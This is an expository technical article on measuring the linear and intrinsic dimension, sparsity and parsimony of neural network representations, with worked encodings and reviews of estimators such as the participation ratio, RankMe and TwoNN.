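# Measuring the parsimony and sparsity of learned neural representations

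## What a representation is, and four ways to store the same information

A representation is the set of internal numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs while producing an output. Two networks can give the same answers from very different internal numbers, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure which set is simpler. Some measures count the dimensions the numbers fill or the parts of the network that are active at once. Others test whether different properties of the input are represented separately, or calculate how many bits it would take to record the numbers in full. The measures often give conflicting results because they capture different things.

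### Units, activations and activation space

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and each position in the output list belongs to one unit (many authors say "neuron"). The number that a unit puts out for a given input is its activation. For the plainest design, the multilayer perceptron, *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) gives the rule for a whole layer in one line, which in slightly different letters reads

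h = σ(Wg + c)

Here g is the list of activations from the previous layer, W is a table of weights, c is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts W and c, which, together with the input, determine the activations.

A layer produces one list of activations for each input, and the lists for a collection of inputs form a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this table, an N × D matrix with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of D units. A row shows what every unit did on one input, and a column shows what one unit did across all the inputs. If a layer of four units processes 10,000 pictures, its activation matrix has 10,000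 rows and 4 columns. The difference between reading by row and by column matters because a layer may respond to a certain picture with only one unit, and that same unit may respond to nearly every other picture.

Each row of the activation matrix is also a point in a D-dimensional space, the activation space, which has one axis per unit. The point's coordinates are the D activations for one input. Neuroscientists use the same representation for recorded brain cells. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call it the state space, with one axis per neuron and one point per pattern of firing. The matrix as a whole is a cloud of points, and most of the measures describe some aspect of the cloud's shape or its position relative to the axes.

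The units' axes form the native basis, but other axes can describe the same cloud equally well. A rotation changes the axes but keeps every distance between points. It multiplies the activation matrix by a square matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity. (Strictly, this condition also allows reflections and reorderings of the units.) A rotation can change every entry in the activation matrix without changing the cloud's shape.

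Whether the native basis deserves special attention depends on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word vectors, the lists of numbers a language model starts with for each word. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to the word vectors and its inverse to the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, but the coordinates are completely different. There is therefore no reason to expect individual coordinates of a word vector to mean anything. A ReLU removes this freedom to change coordinates because it acts on each unit separately and would give different results along different axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis "privileged". A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single units, but does not guarantee it.

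### Factors and features

A factor is a property of the input that varies independently of the others, such as the position or size of a shape in a set of artificial pictures. A feature is a property as the network stores it. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so the further a point lies along that direction, the more of the property the input has. Features and factors need not match one to one, since a network may spread one factor over several features or drop it. The embedding of the factors is the resulting layout, meaning which units or directions carry which factor, and whether they do so along a straight line or a curve.

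Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a diagram of the network's computation. Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own unit, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature more broadly as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the network expresses it. This definition allows curves and surfaces as well as straight directions.

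Researchers partly choose which factors to look for, and their choice can determine what the network appears to do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model that learned the board game Othello from game records. Researchers fitted linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone. The probes were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the probes instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy in a middle layer rose to 99 percent. The model had stored the board along straight directions, but these directions represented each stone's owner rather than its color.

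### Parsimony, sparsity and disentanglement

The same information can take forms that suit different uses. Marr (1982) illustrates this in *Vision* with the numerals 37, XXXVII and 100101, which all stand for the same number. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. A form that makes some information explicit tends to make other information harder to recover.

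For neural representations, three words describe the form:

- A representation is parsimonious when it uses little to store its information.
- It is sparse when few of its parts are active at once.
- It is disentangled when separate factors occupy separate units, or separate sets of directions.

A representation can be sparse without being parsimonious, or the reverse, though people often use the words as if they went together. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, takes examples from the neuroscience literature in which on-off units represent coloured shapes. One scheme gives a unit to every pairing of shape and colour. Only one unit is on at a time, which is as sparse as a code can be, but the scheme needs a great many units and none of them stands for "red". Another scheme gives a unit to each colour and a unit to each shape. It needs fewer units, turns on two for each object,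 and represents colour and shape separately. The most compact scheme numbers the objects in binary and uses only four units. It is the most parsimonious by a count of units, but up to four units are on at a time, and most of the colours and shapes can't be picked out by any weighted sum of the units.

Some authors use "parsimony" for more than one of these ideas. Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, ask for representations that are both compact (economic to store) and structured (efficient to access and use). They ask for both because two representations can have the same intrinsic complexity but very different layouts, so compression alone does not guarantee a useful one. But using one word for both properties makes it hard to say which one a given measure captures, so it is clearer to reserve "parsimony" for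 compactness. "Disentanglement" is defined even more loosely. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports no widely agreed definition beyond the intuition that the factors should be separate.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network does from its internals, have practical reasons to compare representations on these three properties. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but whose hidden units look very different. Kumar and colleagues suspect that such differences affect how well a network generalises and how easily it learns something new, which no test of the finished picture would reveal.

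The form of a representation also determines how much work an explanation takes. Olah argues that if a layer composes its response from independent features, a person can understand it one feature at a time instead of studying every combination. Sparsity makes those features easier to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a dense code reconstructs the activations well, a rotated version may do equally well, so nothing ties the code's coordinates to stable concepts. Preferring codes with few active entries removes much of this ambiguity.

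Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that without a measurable definition of quality, researchers cannot systematically compare one explanation with another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions of some kind, but that there is still no principled, general measure of computational simplicity for the pieces into which it divides a network's weights. Researchers use proxies instead, each of which detects some differences in layout and misses others.

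### Four encodings of two factors

A small example shows those differences. The factors a and b are independent, and each is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. They could be the horizontal and vertical positions of a dot in a square picture. The table shows four ways a layer with four units can store them, with the activations for a dot at a = 0.8, b = 0.6. The constant s is √(5/3), about 1.291.

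| Encoding | Activations of units 1 to 4 | At a = 0.8, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (a, b, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Rotated | (a+b, a−b, a+b, a−b)/2 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Curved | (a, b, s(3a²−1)/2, s(3b²−1)/2) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.594, 0.052) |
| Split | (max(a,0), max(−a,0), max(b,0), max(−b,0)) | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) |

In the aligned encoding, each factor has its own unit and two units stay inactive. The points form a square that lies along two of the native axes.

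The rotated encoding is the same flat square, turned. Factor a now lies along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and factor b along (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. These directions have length one and are perpendicular, so the distances between inputs are unchanged. For instance, the dot at (0.8, 0.6) is at distance 1 from the centre dot in both encodings. But every unit now responds to both factors, and no unit is silent. Olah regards a code that differs from a simple one only by a rotation as "distributed" in a trivial sense, since the geometry is unchanged. That is fair unless the native basis has a special status, in which case a researcher who inspects the units one by one will find the aligned layer easy to read and the rotated layer confusing.

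The curved encoding keeps a and b in units 1 and 2 and adds two units that carry no new information. Unit 3 depends only on a, falling from 1.291 at a = −1 to −0.645 at a = 0 and rising back to 1.291 at a = 1. It is completely determined by a but has no correlation with a over the whole range, and the constant s gives it the same variance as unit 1. The flat square has become a bent sheet that extends into all four dimensions, but two numbers still locate any point on it. Bent layouts also occur in trained networks. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral inside several language models doing two-digit addition.

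The split encoding stores each factor in two units, one for its positive values and another for its negative values. This suits ReLU layers, which can represent a signed quantity with a pair of units even though no activation can be negative. (The other three encodings contain negative numbers, so they could only occur at a point in the network with no ReLU immediately before it.) When the dot moves from a = 0.8 to a = −0.8, the activations change from (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), so a different unit now represents the same factor. At most two units are active for any input. The cloud consists of four flat squares, one for each combination of signs, which meet along their edges.

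Both factors are exactly recoverable from all four encodings. Write u₁ to u₄ for the activations:

- Aligned and curved: a = u₁ and b = u₂.
- Rotated: a = u₁ + u₂ and b = u₁ − u₂. For the example dot, 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
- Split: a = u₁ − u₂ and b = u₃ − u₄, since one member of each pair is always zero.

Each of these recipes is a weighted sum, which is what the next layer computes first. Suppose a unit in that layer needs the quantity 2a + b. Weights of (2, 1, 0, 0) produce it from the aligned or the curved encoding, (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) from the rotated one, and (2, −2, 1, −1) from the split one. All four give 2.2 for the example dot, and they agree for every other dot. Four networks that differed only in this layer and in the weights applied to it would therefore produce identical outputs on every input.

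Exact recovery is generally a weaker property than it appears in this example. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models map different input texts to different internal activations, so the activations in principle determine the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) argues that, although only one answer is correct, computing it efficiently is hard. A representation can thus contain everything about its input in a form that takes a lot of computation to use. The four encodings avoid this problem because at most two additions or subtractions recover both factors from any of them. They differ only in how the layer arranges the factors.

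## Linear dimension: how many directions the activations spread over

The four encodings can be compared by how many linear directions their activations spread over. Activations in a layer of four units can spread over up to four directions, but they may lie in a plane, which has only two, or vary so little in some directions that those hardly matter. A measure of linear dimension summarizes this spread as a single number.

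### Eigenvalues, the participation ratio and effective rank

The calculation starts with the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies over the inputs and how strongly each pair of units varies together. To compute it, subtract each unit's mean from its column of the activation matrix, call the result X, and take

C = XᵀX / N

where N is the number of inputs. Multiplying a direction v by C usually gives a vector that points somewhere else. But for a layer of D units there are always D mutually perpendicular directions for which it gives a multiple of v, so that Cv = λv. Such a direction is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the cloud is longest, the next is the longest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of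 all the units.

The number of eigenvalues above zero is the rank of the matrix. It is a poor count in practice, because noise or rounding error makes almost every eigenvalue slightly positive. The participation ratio is a softer count:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly k. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by one, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out.

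The participation ratios of the four encodings follow from the fact that a factor spread uniformly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3:

- Aligned: the eigenvalues are 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, so PR = (2/3)² / (2/9) = 2.
- Rotated: turning the cloud leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so PR = 2 again.
- Curved: all four units have variance 1/3 and no two of them correlate, so PR = (4/3)² / (4/9) = 4.
- Split: each factor contributes the eigenvalues 1/6 and 1/24, so PR = (5/12)² / (17/288) = 50/17, or about 2.94.

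The split values come from the sum and difference of the two units that share a factor. For factor a, the difference u₁ − u₂ is a and the sum u₁ + u₂ is |a|. Their variances are 1/3 and 1/12, and scaling the two directions to length one halves these to 1/6 and 1/24.

Effective rank is a common alternative based on entropy. It divides each of a set of numbers by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then computes

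effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This measure also equals k when k of the numbers are equal and the rest are zero. Papers differ in which numbers they use. Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition, adopted in *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), uses the singular values of the activation matrix. For centred activations, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026) uses the eigenvalues instead. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "effective rank" for a different quantity, the number of directions needed to reach 95 percent of the variance.

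These choices make no difference to three of the encodings, but they matter a good deal for the split one:

| Measure (centred activations) | Aligned | Rotated | Curved | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for 80% of variance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.94 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.30 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.78 |
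| Directions for 95% of variance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The split encoding's linear dimension ranges from 2 to 4, depending on how much weight the formula gives to weak directions. Published values of "effective rank" are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

### Why bending raises the number

The curved encoding scores twice as high as the aligned one, although it stores the same two factors, because covariance measures only linear relationships. The covariance of a with unit 3 is proportional to the average of a(3a² − 1), which is zero because positive and negative values of a cancel out. The covariance matrix is therefore the same as if a and unit 3 were unrelated.

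The participation ratio also depends on the size of the bend. If units 3 and 4 had a tenth of their current amplitude, the sheet would still extend into all four dimensions, but the ratio would be only 2.04.

A ReLU can produce a bend by itself. Suppose two units receive a and −a. Before the ReLU, the points (a, −a) form a straight line with a participation ratio of 1. The ReLU sets the negative member to zero, which moves every point with positive a onto one axis and every point with negative a onto the other. The line now has a right-angled corner at the origin and spans two directions, with a participation ratio of 25/17, or about 1.47. This is one half of the split encoding. If the layer had more units that switched on at other values of a, the line would have more corners and could span more directions.

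### What the extra directions may be for

Jazayeri and Ostojic interpret such differences by distinguishing the intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to locate a point on the cloud, from the embedding dimension, their name for linear dimension. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, while the embedding dimension reflects how the network or brain processes them.

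Their main example of a gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension is a group of brain cells that track which way a mouse's head is pointing. The activity of these cells forms a ring, so a single angle locates any point on it and the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the ring twists through the state space, so its embedding dimension is much larger.

The usual argument is that such twisting might help linear readout, in which the next stage takes a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose the next layer has to compute whether the dot lies within a certain distance of the centre. This depends on a² + b², which no weighted sum of a and b can produce. In the curved encoding, a² + b² is a weighted sum of units 3 and 4 plus a constant, so one unit in the next layer can do the test without an extra nonlinear step.

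Extra directions can also keep signals separate. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite evidence from monkeys that the motor cortex prepares a movement along directions perpendicular to those it uses to carry the movement out. This may explain how an animal can prepare to move without moving. But an embedding with too many dimensions can generalise badly, since it need not preserve the relationships that carry over to new situations.

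This is a proposal about what to look for, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Jazayeri and Ostojic concede that there is little direct evidence that brain areas communicate through perpendicular linear readouts, and no prior reason to assume that higher areas use linear readouts at all. The case is stronger for artificial networks, where the next layer begins with a weighted sum. Even there, a high linear dimension shows only that more quantities may be available to a linear readout, not that the network uses them.

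### Too few inputs, too few units

The usual estimate of linear dimension is too low when there are few inputs. Ten points span at most nine directions after centring, so a participation ratio computed from ten inputs cannot exceed 9, even if the activations over all possible inputs would spread evenly over a hundred directions.

Chun and colleagues trace the error to pairs of inputs. The participation ratio can also be written as

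PR = (average of |x|²)² / (average of (x·y)²)

where x and y are the centred activations for two inputs drawn independently, and x·y is their inner product. In a cloud with many dimensions, two random points are nearly perpendicular, so (x·y)² is small and the ratio is large. But the standard calculation averages over all pairs in the sample, including each input paired with itself, where the inner product is as large as it can be. With P inputs, these self-pairs make up 1/P of the total. They inflate the denominator and pull the estimate down. The same happens with units when an experimenter can record only some of them, as in nearly every brain recording.

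The correction is to average only over terms in which the inputs are all different and the units are all different. To first order, this removes a shortfall of

γ(γ − 1) × (1/(Pψ) + 1/(Qψ′))

where γ is the true dimension, P the number of inputs and Q the number of units. The constants ψ and ψ′ are at most 1, and they equal 1 when all inputs, or all units, have the same overall strength of response. The shortfall grows with roughly the square of the true dimension. With 500 inputs, every unit available and ψ equal to 1, a true dimension of 50 comes out about 5 too low and a true dimension of 100 about 20 too low. So if a researcher compares two layers on the same small set of inputs, the layer with more dimensions loses more, and the difference between the two looks smaller than it is.

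Chun and colleagues tested the corrected estimate on noisy artificial data with a true dimension of 50. It recovered the right value over a wide range of sample sizes. A small error remained when there were very few inputs or units, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased ratio. They then took random subsets of four brain datasets from mice, macaques and humans. The true dimension of these datasets is unknown, so they checked whether a subset gave the same answer as the full recording. The corrected estimate changed least with sample size.

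In artificial networks, only the limited number of inputs should bias the estimate, since researchers can record every unit. Chun and colleagues confirmed this on Llama 3, a language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and layers of 4,096 units. Correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, and correcting for the number of inputs worked as well as correcting for both. With 48 sentences per language, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. It may therefore be good enough to show a trend across layers even when its absolute value is badly wrong.

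Noise raises the measured dimension because it adds variance along every axis. Chun and colleagues remove this effect by recording activations for the same inputs twice and multiplying those from one recording by those from the other, so that noise that is independent between the two averages out.

### Whether a lower dimension is better

Much of the research on self-supervised learning has assumed that a lower linear dimension is a bad sign, although it should be a good one if parsimony is a virtue. In the most common form of this training, a network learns without labels by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. It can do this too easily by confining its outputs to a few directions, a failure called dimensional collapse.

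Garrido and colleagues proposed effective rank as a warning sign of collapse that needs no labels, and named the measure RankMe. They argue that a linear classifier cannot create directions that its input lacks, so some error is unavoidable if the correct answers vary along more independent directions than the activations span. They conclude that accuracy on the training data can rise with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes.

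The RankMe paper reports tests on 110 models from five training methods, with 11 image datasets. Choosing training settings by the highest effective rank reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, compared with choosing them using labelled ImageNet images. In these tests, a high rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. According to the paper, RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same training method.

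*Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) found that the measure also correlated positively with performance in speech models. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* goes further and counts a higher effective rank as an improvement in itself. It reports a value of 86.4 for its method, against 38.2 for ordinary supervised training.

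RankMe appears less reliable in broader comparisons. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, computed RankMe for 260 vision models and correlated it with the accuracy of a linear classifier on six datasets. Across all models, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. Within a single architecture family, they were much stronger, and significant in 23 of 24 cases.

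But part of that strength may come from the width of the layers, since a wider layer has room for a higher rank and often belongs to a more capable network. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of units, the correlation for one family, RegNet, on the CIFAR-100 pictures went from 0.90 to −0.54. They also suspect that RankMe cannot separate useful variance from noise, because spreading the activations over extra directions raises it even if those directions carry nothing relevant. Low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor in their comparison, while RankMe was significant on only two of the six datasets for the 32 self-supervised models. The test on those models was harsher than RankMe's inventors intended, because it mixed training methods and used activations from an earlier point in the network.

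Studies in other fields also found that effective rank does not reliably track performance. In brain-scan models, *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that ranking models by effective rank did not give the same order as ranking them by how well they detected disease. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models under controlled conditions. They mainly measured the effective rank of the weights that turn the last layer's activations into word scores. The best models often had a high effective rank in these weights, but models with nearly equal losses could differ by a factor of two. Larger batches of training text raised the effective rank without reliably improving the model. The effective rank of the last layer's activations hardly varied between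 training set-ups and did not explain differences in performance either.

Evidence that compression helps comes mostly from classification. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) reports that for networks trained on tabular data, more evenly spread singular values often go with worse performance, and its method improves representations by making the spread less even. Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, describe image classifiers that expand the dimension of their representations in the early layers and compress it in the later ones. Compression pulls the classes further apart but discards detail about the images within each class. When they trained small networks to imitate the layers of a large one, they got the best results from the layers where expansion changes to compression.

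These results conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different sets of activations. RankMe measures the spread of all the activations together, while the argument for compression is mainly about the spread within each class. A network could shrink each of ten classes to a single point, and those ten points could still span nine directions.

Whether a higher effective rank helps a task also depends on which directions carry the useful information. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives an example with two directions whose variances change from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8. This raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96 without losing information. The readout is a ridge regression, a linear fit whose penalty on large weights makes low-variance directions hard to use. With a penalty of 1 and a target of variance 1 that depends on a single direction of variance λ, the squared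 error is 1/(1 + λ)². The change therefore reduces the error from 0.69 to 0.31 if the target depends only on the weaker direction, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.21 if the target depends only on the stronger one.

### Predicting failure on new classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the geometry of a trained network can predict how well it will handle kinds of object it was not trained on. They trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and varied the learning rate, the optimiser and a penalty on large weights. Every network classified more than 99 percent of the training pictures and 88 to 95 percent of the test pictures correctly. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise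 classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly in accuracy on the new classes.

They tried to predict these differences from CIFAR-10 alone. Their candidates included test accuracy, the confidence of the outputs, the share of active units and the average covariance between units. They also tried several geometric measures of the cloud that each class forms:

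- the participation ratio, averaged over classes
- the numerical rank, a count of eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest
- a measure of neural collapse, the tendency of each class to shrink towards a point
- three quantities from a theory of how easily a linear boundary can separate the classes

That theory asks how few dimensions would suffice. Project the activations onto a random subspace, and let N_crit be the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. For P classes,

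N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²))

D_eff is an effective dimension that gives extra weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. R_eff is the spread of a class relative to its centre. The utility, Ψ_eff, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

Lower values of the participation ratio, D_eff and Ψ_eff strongly and consistently predicted worse performance on the new classes. Test accuracy and the share of active units were weak predictors. Neural collapse and the output-based measures were less consistent, while numerical rank was a good predictor in most settings.

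According to the formula, a smaller D_eff makes the original classes easier to separate, so compression that helps with the training task was associated with worse results on another task. Chou and colleagues suggest that a heavily compressed network has specialised in a few features that are enough for its training classes, such as the grass around a cow. The evidence is correlational, because they did not change the geometry directly and test the effect on performance.

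Test accuracy, rather than dimension, was the best predictor on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of the original pictures, where the classes stay the same. Untrained networks have very high dimension but generalise poorly, so high dimension is a good sign only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

Chou and colleagues also measured D_eff and Ψ_eff for 20 public architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights trained on ImageNet. They used these measurements to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets, and made no prediction when the measurements were too close. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 percent), while choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 percent of the time.

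That contrast makes the geometric measures look better than they are. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, so choosing by accuracy always selects the newer set, which usually did worse. In the published results, D_eff and Ψ_eff favoured the older set for every architecture but one. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. On the largest vision transformer, the geometric measures were right for only one of nine datasets. Other markers and pairs of markers, including the plain participation ratio, scored between 62 and 76 percent, so the results on public models give little reason to prefer the more elaborate theory to a simple measure of spread within each class.

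## Intrinsic dimension and what its estimates track

The curved encoding has a participation ratio of 4 but an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two coordinates locate any point on it, however it bends. Intrinsic dimension is defined at vanishingly small distances, where bending makes no difference. But researchers usually have only a few thousand inputs, so they must estimate it from larger distances, which do depend on the embedding.

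### Pointwise dimension

Intrinsic dimension has several definitions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) first defines it as the dimension d of a manifold, a smooth set on which d coordinates are enough to describe the surroundings of any point. The survey also lists three alternatives from topology and fractal geometry and notes that all of them give the same value on sets as regular as manifolds. The estimators that researchers most often apply to neural networks estimate another closely related quantity, the pointwise dimension.

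Draw a ball of radius r around a point x, and let p(r) be the probability that the activations for a random input fall inside it. If the activations lie on a curve, halving the radius halves p(r). On a sheet it divides p(r) by four, and in a solid region by eight. In general p(r) is roughly proportional to rᵈ for small r, and the pointwise dimension is the exponent:

d(x) = limit of log p(r) / log r as r → 0

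In the aligned encoding, the dots spread evenly over a square of area 4, so a small ball of radius r around an interior point contains a fraction p(r) = πr²/4 of them. The quotient log p(r) / log r is 2.10 at r = 0.1 and 2.03 at r = 0.001. It converges to 2 slowly, because the constant π/4 becomes negligible only when r is extremely small.

The other three encodings also have dimension 2:

- Rotated: all distances are the same as in the aligned encoding, so every ball contains the same dots.
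- Curved: two dots are at least as far apart as in the aligned encoding and at most four times as far. A ball of radius r therefore contains every dot within r/4 in the aligned square and none beyond r. Both bounds shrink as r².
- Split: two dots are at most as far apart as in the aligned encoding and at least 1/√2 times as far, so the same argument applies.

Pointwise dimension doesn't change when a layout is altered in a way that keeps distances within fixed factors of their old values, so it carries almost no information about the embedding. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux count d(p − d) separate curvatures at each point of a d-dimensional manifold in a p-dimensional space, so a two-dimensional sheet in a four-unit layer has four at each point. The sheet has dimension 2 whatever values these curvatures take.

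### Estimating the dimension from neighbours

The usual estimators replace the shrinking ball with the distances from each input to its nearest neighbours. They assume that, within those distances, the density of points is roughly constant and the manifold is roughly flat.

Levina and Bickel introduced the maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004. Let Tᵢ be the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and take the distance to the k-th neighbour as given. If the density is constant, the k − 1 nearer neighbours are spread evenly through a ball of radius T_k. The part of the ball within a fraction u of the radius makes up uᵈ of its volume, so each neighbour has probability uᵈ of lying closer than uT_k. The probability density of u is therefore d·uᵈ⁻¹, and the log-likelihood of the observed fractions uᵢ = Tᵢ/T_k is, up to a constant,

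(k − 1) log d + (d − 1) Σ log uᵢ

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives the estimate:

d̂ = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / Tᵢ)

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of a dot are at distances 0.04, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.10. The natural logarithms of 0.10 divided by each of the first three distances are 0.92, 0.51 and 0.11. They add up to 1.53, so the estimated dimension is 3/1.53, or about 1.96. The estimate from a single neighbourhood is very noisy, so researchers combine the results from all inputs.

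TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours. Let μ = T₂/T₁ for each input. By the same volume argument, μ exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ, which makes the average of log μ equal to 1/d. With N inputs the estimate is

d̂ = N / Σ log μ

If five inputs have ratios of 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.0, the natural logarithms of those ratios add up to 2.41, so the estimate is 5/2.41, or about 2.07.

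In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's has a median of 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100. An estimate near 100 therefore depends on differences in distance of about one percent, and small changes in the distances can change it a great deal.

Noise affects the shortest distances most, so *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo et al., 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. Its estimator, Gride, uses the ratio μ of a point's distance to its k₂-th nearest neighbour to its distance to its k₁-th, where k₂ > k₁. If d is the intrinsic dimension, the ball around the point that reaches the nearer neighbour has a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of the volume of the ball that reaches the farther one. This fraction follows a beta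 distribution with parameters k₁ and k₂ − k₁, whatever the value of d. For the first two neighbours, the distribution is uniform and Gride is the same as TwoNN. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) gives a closed formula for the most likely d when the two neighbours are consecutive, but in general it must be found numerically.

Researchers often set k₂ = 2k₁. When both are large, the smaller ball has about half the volume of the larger one, so d is roughly log 2 / log μ. If the 64th neighbour is typically 3.5 percent further away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 20.

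Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, modified DANCo, an estimator that combines distances with the angles between neighbours, by replacing its first-neighbour ratios with Gride ratios. They tested the change on 24 artificial manifolds. When the noise was 40 percent as large as the typical spacing between neighbours, the mean error fell from 27.7 to 17.6 percent.

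In a larger neighbourhood, the density is less likely to be constant and the manifold is less likely to be nearly flat. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) addresses this by plotting the estimate against k and choosing, by eye, a value where the curve levels off. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) proposes choosing a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

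### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic study of how these estimates change across the layers of a network. They applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. For each of the seven largest categories, they passed 500 images through a network and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting activations at successive layers.

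The estimated intrinsic dimension typically rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network, and was often around ten at the output. These estimates are far below the number of units, which is in the hundreds of thousands in some early layers of VGG-16.

Ansuini and colleagues then estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer mistakes on test images. The correlation between the estimate and the error rate was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

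The correlation does not show that a low dimension causes accuracy, because the sample was small, with fourteen networks from three families, and the more accurate networks also differed in depth and design. In a later, larger comparison by Arputharaj and colleagues, low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor, which gives the correlation some support.

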